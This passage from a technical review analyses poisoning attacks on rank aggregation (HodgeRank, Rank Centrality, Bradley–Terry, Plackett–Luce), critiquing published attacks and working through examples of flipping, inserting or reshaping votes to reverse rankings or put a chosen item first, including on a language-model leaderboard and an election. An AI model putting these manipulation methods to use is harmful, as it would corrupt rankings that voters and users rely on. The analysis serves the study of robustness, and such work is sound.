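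The group considered the dynamic attack impractical because it requires the ranker's fitted scores. This seems a minor obstacle, since their static attacker already has the data and algorithm needed to compute them.

### The static attack

The static attacker does without the fitted scores and solves a min–max problem,

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i\neq j}q_{ij}r_{ij}^2,$$

where $N=n(n-1)$ is the number of ordered pairs. This time $q$ lies in a Wasserstein ball. Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into another, and the cost here is the change in each vote share. In the formulas that the attack uses, $\alpha$ limits the mean squared change, $\frac1N\sum(q_{ij}-p_{ij})^2$. The calculation has three steps.

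1. The attacker replaces the inner maximum with a formula, which leaves a regularised least-squares problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}r_{ij}^2+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{4N}\sum_{i\neq j}r_{ij}^2}.$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary HodgeRank fit. The square-root term weights every ordered pair equally, regardless of how many votes the pair has, and is smallest when all scores are equal. A larger $\alpha$ therefore pulls the scores closer together.

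2. Using the resulting scores, the attacker computes $\lambda=\sqrt{\sum r_{ij}^2/(16N\alpha)}$ and sets

$$q_{ij}=\max\left(0,\ p_{ij}+\frac{r_{ij}^2-c}{2\lambda}\right),$$

with $c$ chosen so that the shares sum to one. Votes that contradict the scores gain weight and votes that agree with them lose it.

3. The attacker multiplies by the number of votes, plus any permitted extra votes, and rounds.

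All this is fast. For 100 items it took about 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

With $\alpha=0.001$, these steps delete ten of the 40 votes in the four-item data that agreed with the order A, B, C, D and add thirteen to the 20 that contradicted it. This leaves 30 votes that agree and 33 that contradict, and HodgeRank returns D, C, B, A. At a tenth of that budget, the order doesn't change. A budget of 0.001 allowed 23 changes to a set of sixty votes here, so $\alpha$ should not be read as the fraction of votes changed. An attacker who can only flip votes needs at least eleven flips for the same reversal.

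The reversal also does not solve the min–max problem, whose solution produces a tie. The loss is convex in the scores and linear in the shares, so swapping the minimum and maximum does not change the answer. The attacker is then looking for the data that fit *every* ranking as badly as possible, and in those data each item wins as often as it loses. In the example, ten flips give five votes each way on all six pairs, which is just within the budget. The published steps go past this tie. Step 2 gives the squared error twice the weight it has in the min–max problem, and carrying out the inner maximisation gives fourth powers under the square root where the published formula has squares.

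### Results on simulated and real data

The simulations used 10, 20, 50 or 100 items. The clean votes all agreed with the true order, and the attacker had no extra votes. The table gives Kendall's tau between the true and fitted rankings. Tau was essentially 1 before each attack.

| Budget $\alpha$ | Static, 10 items | Static, 50 items | Static, 100 items | Dynamic, 10 items | Dynamic, 100 items |
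|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.73 | −0.77 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1.00 | 0.63 | −0.82 | −0.73 | −0.76 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1.00 | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| $10^{-3}$ | −0.69 | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.73 | 1.00 |
| $10^{-2}$ | −1.00 | −0.66 | −0.69 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| $10^{-1}$ | −0.82 | −0.72 | −0.75 | 0.38 | −0.64 |
| 1 | −0.91 | −0.77 | −0.83 | −0.42 | −0.94 |

As a baseline, the group inserted 5 per cent random comparisons and deleted another 5 per cent at random. Tau stayed between 0.94 and 0.97.

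The static attack goes from almost harmless to a near-complete reversal within one or two rows, and beyond that point a bigger budget doesn't reliably do more damage. Under the dynamic attack with 100 items, the ranking is badly wrong at the smallest budget, perfect at $10^{-3}$ and almost reversed at 1. The group compares $\alpha$ here to a regularisation setting, which can improve a fit or harm it.

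This doesn't explain the top row. A chi-squared divergence of $10^{-6}$ lets an attacker move at most 0.07 per cent of the votes. It also rules out any weight on a kind of vote absent from the clean data. The simulated data contained no false votes, so the dynamic attack as written could not have added any. One possible explanation is that the group measured the distance from a distribution that gives every ordered pair equal weight, which is how they first define the clean distribution. Data close to that distribution would have lost most of the original signal before the attacker did anything.

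The first of three real data sets came from 94 annotators who looked at pairs of faces from a set of 30 images and picked the older one. They made 8,017 comparisons, about a fifth of them wrong. Without an attack, the fitted ranking had a tau of 0.69 with the true ages. The static attack lowered tau to −0.66 at $\alpha=10^{-2}$ but raised it to 0.78 at $10^{-5}$, and the random baseline raised it to 0.74. The dynamic attack gave −0.55 at $10^{-6}$, a budget of about six votes, and 0.68 at $10^{-2}$.

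The second set came from 64,081 ballots for 14 candidates in the Meath constituency at the 2002 Irish general election, converted into 652,817 comparisons. The reference ranking was the order of first-preference votes. The clean fit agreed with it only moderately (tau 0.47) and put the candidate with the most first preferences in 13th place. Random changes had almost no effect. The static attack raised tau to 0.58 at $10^{-4}$, then lowered it to −0.38 at $10^{-3}$ and −0.47 at $10^{-2}$, the value that reversing the clean ranking would give. The dynamic attack mostly raised agreement with the election result, to 0.54 at four of its seven budgets.

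In the third, a survey of preferences among ten kinds of sushi, the static attack left the ranking intact at budgets up to $10^{-4}$ and almost reversed it at $10^{-3}$. In the ten-item simulation, the shift also occurred between these two budgets.

### How much data the attacker changed

These results show that someone can compute damaging data quickly, but they are weak evidence that rankings are vulnerable to small amounts of poison. In the ten-item simulations, the group found that whenever tau was negative, votes against the true order outnumbered votes for it. The clean data contained no false votes and the attacker had no extra votes to add, so the attacker must have replaced more than half of the data. Any reasonable ranking method reverses its order when most votes are reversed.

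The random baseline is also not a fair comparison, because it changed about a tenth of the data. Testing whether clever choices matter would require random changes of the same size as the static attack's.

This is hard to see from the budget because $\alpha$ is a distance between distributions, not a number of votes. The root-mean-square change per ordered pair can be as large as $\sqrt\alpha$ times the total number of votes.

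| Data | Budget at which tau turned negative | Typical change allowed per ordered pair | Average votes per ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | $10^{-4}$ | 80 | 9 |
| Irish election | $10^{-3}$ | 20,600 | 3,600 |

At these settings the budget doesn't limit the attacker. Adding items also divides the votes among more pairs, which shrinks each pair's share, so the same $\alpha$ permits a much larger relative change with 100 items than with 10. This probably explains part of the earlier collapse in the 100-item column.

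The group later objected in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) that such attacks rewrite votes the ranker has already collected, although nobody can change the result of a finished match or a ballot already cast. The attacker in that paper can only insert new comparisons while votes are still being collected. The 2021 attacks also could not choose a winner, a problem that Ma and colleagues took up in 2022.

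### Including the refit, on Bradley–Terry data

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, come closer to the two-level problem. They attack the Bradley–Terry likelihood and count their budget in comparisons. They estimate how the scores will respond to each change with an influence function, a first-order prediction of the refit that uses the same weighted Laplacian that gave the leverage of a Bradley–Terry flip. Because tau changes in jumps, they replace each pair's agreement or disagreement with a smooth function of the score gap. They then select the changes with the largest predicted damage and refit the model to measure the actual damage.

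On 57,477 human votes comparing 64 language models, flipping 30 selected votes (0.05 per cent) lowered tau to about 0.985, while flipping 30 random votes left it close to 1. Selection mattered, but a tau of 0.985 means that only about 15 of the 2,016 model pairs changed order. On 278 matches among ten tennis players, flipping 30 selected results brought tau close to 0. This larger effect reflects both the sparser comparisons and the attacker's larger share of the data, since 30 flips are 11 per cent of the matches.

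The estimates assume small changes, and selecting votes one by one from a single set of predictions may miss combinations that do more damage together. The measured drops in tau are therefore lower bounds on the damage 30 flips could do.

Yao, Zheng and Long (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity of Maximum-Likelihood Pairwise Ranking in Computational Decision Systems*, found no such advantage in choosing which comparisons to flip. They flipped 0.1 per cent of the comparisons in a 100-item data set to shift a chosen ranking. Their search algorithm moved it 14.6 places on average, and random flips moved it 14.8. On simulated Bradley–Terry data with 30 items, the same budget moved the target by only one place. These experiments don't show whether random flips did as well as the search because the search is poor or because many different flips have a similar effect.

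## Attacks that put a chosen item first

An attack that scrambles a ranking is hard to optimise because every change to the data also changes the scores. An attacker who wants a particular winner can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the scores first and then looking for data that produce them. Ma and colleagues did this in 2022 for HodgeRank and Rank Centrality. In 2024, Ma and colleagues presented an attack for someone who can only add comparisons while voting is open.

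### Running HodgeRank backwards

HodgeRank's scores satisfy one equation per item. With $g_{ij}=s_i-s_j$ for the score gaps, each equation can be written as

$$\sum_{j}\Big[y_{ij}\,(1-g_{ij})-y_{ji}\,(1+g_{ij})\Big]=0 .$$

Given the counts, the ranker solves these linear equations for the scores. The equations are also linear in the counts, so given the scores, the attacker can solve for the counts instead. The attack has three steps.

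1. Rearrange the fitted scores so that the chosen item gets the highest one and the others keep their order.
2. Find the non-negative counts $\tilde y$ that satisfy the equations for those scores and minimise $\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}(\tilde y_{ij}-y_{ij})^2$.
3. Round to whole votes.

The second step is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. Ma and colleagues require exact scores because requiring only first place would lead to an integer program. They also work with vote shares and add a small penalty on large scores to make the fit unique.

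In the four-item example, putting D first this way gives D, A, B and C the scores 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 and changes the three pairs that involve D.

| Pair | Original votes | Least-squares solution | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| D against A | 2–8 | 4.8–3.8 | 5–4 |
| D against B | 3–7 | 5.0–2.2 | 5–2 |
| D against C | 4–6 | 5.3–0.8 | 5–1 |

The other counts move by less than half a vote and round back to their old values. The attacker has added six votes for D and deleted fourteen against it, and HodgeRank returns D, A, B, C. These 20 changes to the counts give D a larger lead than the attacker needed, since eight flips, which make 16 changes, were enough to put D first.

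### What the fixed-point theorem proves

Ma and colleagues describe the target scores as a fixed point. If the attacker turns the target scores into data and the ranker then computes scores from that data, the ranker recovers the target scores. They prove this for an attacker who can see and change all the data, provided the least-squares problem has a solution.

That condition is easy to meet when the target is a rearrangement of the fitted scores. The attacker can rename the items in every record, so that D gets A's results, A gets B's, and so on. The names don't affect how HodgeRank computes scores, so it returns the rearranged scores. In the example, this amounts to twelve flips.

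The theorem therefore shows that control is possible when there is no limit on how much the attacker can change the data. The attack minimises the squared changes, but even the smallest change that works can be large. Ma and colleagues leave attacks with a limit on the changes as an open question.

They also present the attack as a game and cite a theorem that continuous games have a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. This adds little, because the theorem requires compact strategy sets and they let the ranker choose from all of $\mathbb{R}^n$, which is not compact. Even if an equilibrium exists, it need not favour the attacker.

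### Attackers with partial knowledge

If an attacker can see and change only some of the votes and solves the problem above for those votes alone, the hidden votes pull the scores back towards the honest ranking. The attack would produce the target scores exactly only if the hidden votes already satisfied the equations for those scores, which the attacker cannot arrange.

In the attack by Ma and colleagues, the attacker constructs a substitute for the hidden votes. This substitute must reproduce the ranker's published scores when combined with the original visible votes, and produce the target scores when combined with the altered ones. The attacker solves for the substitute and the alterations jointly, again minimising the squared change to the visible votes.

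The published scores only weakly constrain the hidden data. With four items, they give three independent equations for twelve unknown counts. If the visible votes alone reproduce the published scores, there could be no hidden votes, or a hundred times as many in the same proportions. The visible votes would decide the ranking in the first case and hardly affect it in the second. The optimisation also selects a stand-in that fits the scores and minimises the required change, so it tends to underestimate the resistance.

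An attacker who knows only the final order makes up scores that match it and then rearranges those scores. Ma and colleagues did not test incomplete data together with imperfect feedback, and they leave open what fixed points exist in that case.

### Rank Centrality: choosing where the walker goes

Rank Centrality scores each item by $\pi_i$, the share of time that a random walker spends on it. The attacker chooses these shares, then solves $\pi^\top P=\pi^\top$ for the transition matrix $P$ instead of for $\pi$. Many matrices satisfy the equation, and Ma and colleagues give two constructions.

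One is reversible, meaning that the walker crosses from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$:

$$\pi_iP_{ij}=\pi_jP_{ji}.$$

The construction starts with the item that has the smallest share, $\pi_1$. The walker always leaves this item, moving to item $j$ with probability $\pi_j/(1-\pi_1)$, and returns to it from every other item with probability $\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)$. The same procedure then fills in the rest of the matrix, one item at a time. The other construction is irreversible. From any item below the top one, the walker can only stay put or move to a stronger item, so it can return to weaker items only from the top item.

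Ma and colleagues look for the matrices with the right shares in which the walker's running averages settle fastest in the worst case. They argue that this helps when some votes are unknown, but it's unclear why it would, because Rank Centrality calculates the long-run shares directly and never simulates the walk. This criterion also doesn't keep the new data close to the old.

The attacker still has to turn the matrix into votes, and here the two constructions differ. Rank Centrality divides each count by the total for its pair, so it uses only the ratio of $P_{ij}$ to $P_{ji}$. In a reversible matrix, that ratio gives

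$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_{ij}+P_{ji}}=\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_i+\pi_j},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the ranker recovers the intended shares. To give D, A, B and C shares of 0.43, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11, D has to win about 61 per cent of its votes against A, 70 per cent against B and 80 per cent against C. With ten votes per pair, that again takes twelve flips.

An irreversible matrix does not provide this protection. If the attacker sets the votes in proportion to the matrix's entries, D wins only about 25 per cent of the votes between C and D. Rank Centrality then puts A first with a share of 0.39 and D second with 0.32.

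### How well the 2022 attacks worked

The simulations used ten items and 50 data sets. The target ranking moved the second item to first place and left the rest alone. Ma and colleagues compared their attacks with three baselines:

- random insertions and deletions;
- a naive attack that adds votes agreeing with the target ranking and removes votes that contradict it;
- a model-based attack that adds or removes votes according to their Bradley–Terry probability under the target scores.

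Each baseline made as many changes to the counts as the attack it was compared with. The measures were Kendall's tau against the target ranking and the chosen item's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the item comes first, 0.5 if second, and so on.

Only the new attacks reliably put the chosen item first, though the irreversible attack on Rank Centrality did not when the attacker knew only the final order. The high tau values are less impressive than they look, because the target ranking differs from the honest one in only one of 45 pairs, so an attacker who did nothing would already score 0.96. The baselines are also weak, because none concentrates on votes between the top two items, which is the obvious way to swap them.

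In one simulated HodgeRank attack, the correlation between the original and altered vote counts was 0.999. This attack, too, only swapped the top two items, and it cut the votes for the old leader over the new one by 40. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that minor changes can produce any ranking an attacker wants.

They then tried several targets on the Irish election data and the face-age comparisons. The table shows how many targets reached first place.

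| Data and attacker's knowledge | HodgeRank | Rank Centrality, reversible attack | Rank Centrality, irreversible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election: all data, exact scores | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Election: all data, order only | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Election: part of the data, exact scores | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Faces: all data, exact scores | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Faces: all data, order only | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
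| Faces: part of the data, exact scores | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Both the HodgeRank attack and the reversible one still worked when some of the data was hidden, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. In the face data, however, the attacks often badly disrupted the rest of the ranking. With all the data and exact scores, tau between the target and the result was 0.16 to 0.34 for HodgeRank, although under the theorem the result should match the whole target ranking. Rounding may be part of the reason, since these data have only about nine votes per ordered pair. An organiser who knew roughly what ranking to expect would probably notice such a result.

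Ma and colleagues attribute the failures of the irreversible construction to its complexity, and the information lost when Rank Centrality normalises each pair may also contribute. They suggest that irreversible matrices could help rankings resist attack. However, the attacker chooses which construction to use, and the reversible one works against the same ranking method.

### Adding votes while the count is still open

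The attacker in the 2024 paper doesn't know which honest comparisons are still to come. In each turn, some honest comparisons arrive, and the attacker sees part of the data collected so far and then inserts a few false comparisons. Someone who casts false votes on a public leaderboard is in much the same position.

An attacker who can insert votes but not flip them needs more false votes. In the four-item example, eight flips were enough to put D first in HodgeRank, but insertion takes 14 votes, eleven for D over A and three for D over B. The false votes then make up 19 per cent of the data. Spreading them evenly over A, B and C takes 21 votes, because a vote for D over C does not lower A's score.

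**Sampling.** A ranker may keep only a random sample of the votes. Ma and colleagues analyse two common schemes. Bernoulli sampling keeps each comparison with a fixed probability. Reservoir sampling keeps a fixed number, and new arrivals replace old ones at random so that every comparison seen so far is equally likely to be in the sample. They prove that if the sample is large enough, the proportions in it are close to those in the stream, even when later comparisons depend on earlier ones. For a dependent stream, the reservoir has to hold at least

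$$\frac{10\,\big(\ln|\mathcal C'|+\ln(2/\delta)\big)}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons, where $|\mathcal C'|$ is the number of different possible comparisons, $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed error in a proportion and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. For ten items, with both set to 0.05, this is about 33,000.

Random sampling filters out neither false nor honest votes, so the attacker succeeds only if the mix of false and honest votes in the stream already favours the target.

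At each step, the attacker fits Bradley–Terry scores and looks for the alternative scores that order the items differently but are hardest to distinguish from the fitted ones. The attacker then sets the probability of inserting each possible vote to make that closest alternative as easy as possible to rule out. In effect, the attacker adds votes on the pairs whose order is least certain.

To decide when to stop, the attacker compares two fits for every pair, the best one with $i$ above $j$ and the best one with $j$ above $i$. One version of the rule stops when the log-likelihoods of the two fits differ, for every pair, by at least

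$$z=|\log\chi|\left(1+|\log\chi|^{-\alpha}\right).$$

Here $\chi$ is the penalty for one inserted vote relative to the penalty for one pair in the wrong order, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\chi=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the data must favour one order of each pair by about 850 to 1. A stricter version sums the remaining doubt over all pairs.

Ma and colleagues prove that with complete knowledge this policy is asymptotically optimal. As $\chi$, the cost assigned to false votes, approaches zero, the ratio of the policy's total expected cost to the lowest possible cost approaches 1. The number of insertions grows only with $|\log\chi|$, so reducing $\chi$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles it.

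The proof may also not fit the attack. The method of choosing votes and parts of the proof come from *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Design for Rank Aggregation* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2017), which aims to learn an honest ranking with as few comparisons as possible. A decisive result in either direction serves that aim, but an attacker needs the result to go one way, and the stopping rule depends only on the size of the difference, not its direction. The proof also assumes that comparisons are drawn from a model whose scores come from the attacker's prior, while honest votes follow the real scores.

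**Robust estimation.** When the attacker sees only part of the data, the observed vote shares $p_{ij}$ may be misleading. Ma and colleagues therefore allow for all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance $\gamma$ of the observed one. This turns the Bradley–Terry objective into

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\left(p_{ij}+\sqrt{\gamma}\right)\log p_{ij}(\theta),$$

where $p_{ij}(\theta)$ is the model's probability that $i$ beats $j$. The correction is simpler than its derivation suggests, since it adds the same constant to every vote share. With sixty votes and $\sqrt\gamma=0.01$, it is the same as adding 0.6 of a vote in each direction to every pair. This pulls the scores together and keeps the attacker from reading too much into a few observations. The attacker also restricts the fit to scores near the target. None of this comes with a guarantee of success.

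### How well the sequential attack worked

In their experiments, Ma and colleagues tested a simpler attack than the one in the theorems. They left out the sampling step and set the number of insertions per turn by hand instead of using the stopping rule. The attacker had an 80 or 90 per cent chance of seeing each new honest sample and skipped the turn if it did not see one, so the numbers of false votes below are upper limits.

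| Data | Honest comparisons | Turns × insertions | False votes, at most | Share of final data, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 10 items | 744 | 75 × 5 | 375 | 34% |
| Faces, 30 items | 8,017 | 401 × 10 | 4,010 | 33% |
| Irish election, 14 candidates | 652,817 | 6,528 × 5 | 32,640 | 5% |

In the simulation, the attacker wanted to move the third item to first place and make one more swap lower down. Across 50 orderings of the honest data, the attack on HodgeRank almost always produced the entire target ranking. Against Rank Centrality, it usually produced the right winner but not the whole order. A greedy baseline, which inserted only wins for the chosen item and spread them evenly over its opponents, had a median reciprocal rank of 0.5 against HodgeRank. Random insertions gave a mean tau of 0.77, slightly below the 0.82 with no attack.

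On the real data, the attacker tried to promote the second, third and fourth items in turn, and the attack put each of them first under both HodgeRank and Rank Centrality. The greedy baseline also put the second and third items first under HodgeRank, but only the second under Rank Centrality. On the face data, a baseline that inserted any vote consistent with the target order came closer than the new attack to the full target order under HodgeRank (tau of 0.52 to 0.64, against 0.44 to 0.55), but it never put the chosen item first.

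The election result is the strongest because adding at most 5 per cent to the data put the fourth candidate first and reproduced the rest of the target ranking exactly. In the other two experiments, up to a third of the final data was false, and a ranking method would need unusual protection to withstand that much.

### What a cost-aware attack would look like

Neither study looks for the smallest attack that works. Ma and colleagues define efficiency as the fewest changes needed for success, but their experiments give every method the same number of changes. The results show that the baselines failed at that number, but not how many changes the baselines or the proposed method needed to succeed.

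An attacker trying to minimise effort would require only that the chosen item come first, minimise the number of changes rather than the sum of their squares, and give insertions, deletions and flips separate weights. Each choice affects the result even with four items. Before rounding, the least-squares attack makes about 21 changes to the counts. Keeping its target scores but minimising the number of changes lowers this to about 17. Dropping the target scores and requiring only that D come first lowers it to 14. If a flip takes the same effort as an insertion, the eight flips take less effort than those 14 changes.

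*Assigning Stationary Distributions to Sparse Stochastic Matrices* (2023) offers a starting point for attacking Rank Centrality, because it looks for small changes to an existing matrix instead of building a new one. In its example, a random walker on a ring of four nodes spends a quarter of its time on each. To change the shares to 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the method leaves the first two nodes alone, halves the rate at which the walker leaves the third, and cuts the rate for the fourth to a quarter of its original value. An attacker on Rank Centrality can't change the rate of leaving an item on its own, because flipping a vote from a loss to a win for the chosen item both slows the walker's departure from that item and speeds up its arrival. An attack that flips the fewest votes would have to account for this link and flip only whole votes.

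## What a corrupted full ranking does under Plackett–Luce

The published attacks on rank aggregation, including both by Ma and colleagues, change pairwise comparisons. Nobody appears to have published an attack on Plackett–Luce estimation itself, but we can still work out what a false k-way label can do because the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per label.

### The pull of one label

The logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability of an ordering $i_1\succ\dots\succ i_k$ is

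$$\sum_{r=1}^{k-1}\left(\theta_{i_r}-\log\sum_{s=r}^{k}e^{\theta_{i_s}}\right).$$

Its slope with respect to an item's score is the label's pull on that item. A positive pull raises the score, and at the fitted scores the pulls of all the labels on each item add up to zero. Write $q_r$ for the model's probability that the rater picks the item at stage $r$, given what is left. The pull on the item in place $m$ is

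$$g_m=1-\sum_{r=1}^{m}q_r\quad(m<k),\qquad g_k=-\sum_{r=1}^{k-1}q_r .$$

An item gets 1 for being picked, minus the sum of its chances of being picked at each stage up to and including that one. The last item is never picked ahead of anything, so it gets only the subtractions. Han and Xu derive the same condition with the sign reversed.

With four items of equal score, each remaining item's chance of being picked next is 1/4, then 1/3, then 1/2. The first-place item therefore gets a pull of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and the last-place item gets −(1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2) ≈ −1.08. Under rank breaking, an item's pull is its wins minus its expected wins. The top item wins three comparisons and its expected number is 1.5, so its pull is 1.5, or 0.25 if the ranker averages over the six pairs.

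| Place | Plackett–Luce pull | Six pairs, summed | Six pairs, averaged | Score shift, Plackett–Luce | Score shift, rank breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Second | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Third | −0.08 | −0.5 | −0.08 | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| Last | −1.08 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.017 | −0.015 |

The last two columns show roughly how far one extra label moves the fitted scores when 100 honest raters have already ranked the same four items. The pulls alone can't be compared across methods, because a method with larger pulls also has a more sharply curved likelihood, which reduces how far a given pull moves the scores. Averaging over the six pairs divides every pull by six, including the honest ones, so it doesn't change the fitted scores if every label has the same length. It does change them when some labels are longer than others or when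 the fit penalizes large scores.

### Burying a strong item

The pull on an item cannot exceed 1, since the rater picks each item at most once. It can approach $-(k-1)$ when the item is so strong that the model gives it a probability near 1 of being picked at every stage, but the rater puts it last. A label with more items can therefore pull an item down harder. Unaveraged rank breaking has symmetric limits, $-(k-1)$ and $k-1$.

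If one item is ten times as strong as each of three equal rivals, a label that puts it last pulls its score down by 2.51. If the item is instead a tenth as strong as each rival, a label that puts it first pulls its score up by only 0.97. Rank breaking gives 2.73 in both cases. The difference arises because the model builds an ordering from the top, one choice at a time, so putting the strong item last takes three unlikely choices and putting the weak item first takes only one.

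The asymmetry carries over to the fitted scores. Suppose that honest labels follow the model, data are plentiful, and the false labels order the other three items at random. Plackett–Luce then gives the strong item the same score as its rivals once about 38 per cent of all labels falsely put it last. Raising the weak item to the level of its rivals takes 54 per cent. With rank breaking, either attack takes 45 per cent. An attacker facing a Plackett–Luce fit should therefore prefer pushing down a strong rival to promoting a weak item, if that serves the attacker's purpose.

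### Swaps, promotions and reversals

Suppose a rater's honest label would be A, B, C, D, but the rater submits something else. With equal scores, the pulls on the four items change as follows.

| False label | Change under Plackett–Luce (A, B, C, D) | Change under summed rank breaking (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D (swap at the top) | −0.33, +0.33, 0, 0 | −1, +1, 0, 0 |
| A, B, D, C (swap at the bottom) | 0, 0, −1, +1 | 0, 0, −1, +1 |
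| D, A, B, C (last to first) | −0.33, −0.50, −1, +1.83 | −1, −1, −1, +3 |
| D, C, B, A (full reversal) | −1.83, −0.50, +0.50, +1.83 | −3, −1, +1, +3 |

Under rank breaking, swapping two neighbours has the same effect anywhere in the ranking. Under Plackett–Luce, swapping the items in places $m$ and $m+1$ changes each pull by $1/(k-m)$. A swap at the bottom therefore has three times the effect of one at the top when there are four items, and nine times when there are ten. A rater who wants B to overtake A gains little by swapping them at the top of a long list and much more by moving A to the bottom.

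Full reversal helps D no more than moving D to first place, because D ends up first either way, but it adds damage to A. At the fitted scores of the earlier four-item example, where A is the strongest, the reversed label pulls A down by 1.52 and D up by 0.88, and leaves B almost where it was.

Some changes affect only the Plackett–Luce fit. Suppose one rater submits A, B, C, D and another submits D, C, B, A, and an attacker swaps A and B in both rankings. The first swap takes a win over B from A and the second restores it, so the pairwise counts don't change, and neither do the Borda, Bradley–Terry, HodgeRank and Rank Centrality scores. Under Plackett–Luce with equal scores, however, the log-likelihood gradient for A's score rises by 0.67 and the gradient for B's falls by the same amount. This happens because A moves from first and last to second and third, and a last place lowers the gradient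 more than a first place raises it. An organiser who checks only the pairwise counts would miss this change.

### Which comparisons the ranker keeps

Rankers sometimes use only some of the pairs in a label, either to save computation or because raters gave only part of an order. Under Plackett–Luce, using all the pairs is consistent, meaning the fitted scores converge to the true ones as honest data accumulate, but not every selection of pairs is consistent.

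Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that comparing only neighbouring places (first against second, second against third, and so on) gives an inconsistent estimator unless all the items are equally good. In their simulations with up to 1,000 rankings, using all pairs gave about the same squared error as a converged maximum-likelihood fit, while using only neighbouring pairs gave a larger error.

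In the four-item example, A beats D in 79 per cent of all full orderings, but in only 61 per cent of those where A and D take the top two places. This is because D reaches the top two mainly when the rater likes D unusually well. Keeping only those comparisons therefore shrinks the estimated gap between A and D, even though every answer is honest. An attacker who can delete parts of honest labels but not rewrite them can exploit this effect.

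*Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) gives the exact condition. If the ranker uses the comparison between place $m$ and any lower place, it must use the comparisons between place $m$ and all lower places. Each such group records one choice from a known set, and under Plackett–Luce the odds between two members of the set don't depend on the others. A mirror-image rule applies to the model in which items are chosen from worst to best. In that model the limits on the pulls are also swapped, and promoting a weak item becomes the more effective attack.

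When a rater gives only a partial order, some of the pairwise comparisons it implies are not safe to use. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give the example of a rater who ranks *a* above five other items and *e* above only *f*, with *b*, *c* and *d* partly ordered in between. These answers imply 13 comparisons, but only six are safe: the five wins of *a*, and the win of *e* over *f*. Both *a* and *e* are separators, meaning items known to rank above or below every other item, with at least one item below them. Using all 13 comparisons with equal weight can leave an error that no amount of honest data removes.

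Khetan and Oh recommend dividing the weight of each separator's comparisons by the number of items below it, so every separator counts as one choice. In simulations with 1,024 items, where each rater saw 128 and gave eight separators, this method's squared error fell in proportion to the number of raters. An equal-weight fit to the same number of randomly chosen pairs was inconsistent, though it could be more accurate when data were scarce.

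These weights suit non-malicious noise, but they make it easier to bury a strong item. In the earlier test with one item ten times as strong as its rivals, false labels bring it level with them at 33 per cent of the data, compared with 45 per cent under equal weights. Lifting the weak item takes 59 per cent.

Keeping only each rater's first choice has the opposite effect. Bringing the strong item level with its rivals then takes 68 per cent false answers, but 23 per cent are enough to lift the weak one. Whether promotion or burial requires a smaller share of false answers therefore depends on which comparisons the ranker uses.

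It also determines how much an attacker gains by controlling part of a label. Suppose an attacker can dictate one place and the rest of the order is missing. "D first" makes D a separator and yields three usable comparisons. "A last" yields none, because no item above A has a known order relative to the other two, so a ranker who follows the consistency rule must discard the answer. The exact Plackett–Luce likelihood would sum over the six possible orders of the other items and pull A down by the full 1.08 when the scores are equal. Discarding the answer gives little protection anyway, because an attacker who can submit a whole label only has to invent an order for B, C and D.

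### CoarsenRank

One attempt at a robust Plackett–Luce fit is CoarsenRank, which Pan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification*, designed for data that the model does not describe well. They assume that the recorded rankings lie within some distance of a set that does follow the model, and they average over that unknown distance. After some approximation, this amounts to raising the likelihood of every label to the same power,

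$$\tau=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+N},$$

where $N$ is the number of labels and a smaller $\alpha$ means less trust in the data. With 5,000 labels and $\alpha=1{,}000$, the data count for as much as 833 labels would in an ordinary fit. However many labels arrive, they never count for more than $\alpha$.

This is weak protection against a deliberate attacker, because it reduces the weight of false and honest labels equally. If a fifth of the labels are false, they still supply a fifth of the likelihood. Only the prior, the assumptions about the strengths before any data arrive, gains influence. With the prior that Pan and colleagues use and a very small $\tau$, their update formula makes an item's strength proportional to the number of labels that include it and don't rank it last. An attacker could still lower that count by ranking the item last.

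Pan and colleagues tested the method on four data sets without any planted attack:

- 12,728 comparisons of the reading difficulty of 490 texts;
- 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi each, out of 100 kinds;
- 3,074 three-way rankings of 18 pictures of children's expressions;
- 3,619 rankings of coursework by students, covering 219 submissions.

They report better agreement with the reference order than an ordinary Plackett–Luce fit on all four datasets, with about as much computation. The sushi result means little, since the reference order was itself a Plackett–Luce fit. Two rival methods that estimate each rater's reliability did well on the pictures, where every rater gave at least 60 rankings, but gained little on the other three datasets, where many raters gave only a few. Estimating reliability seems the more promising approach against false labels because it can treat raters differently,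 but an attacker with many single-use accounts would leave it almost no data on each one.

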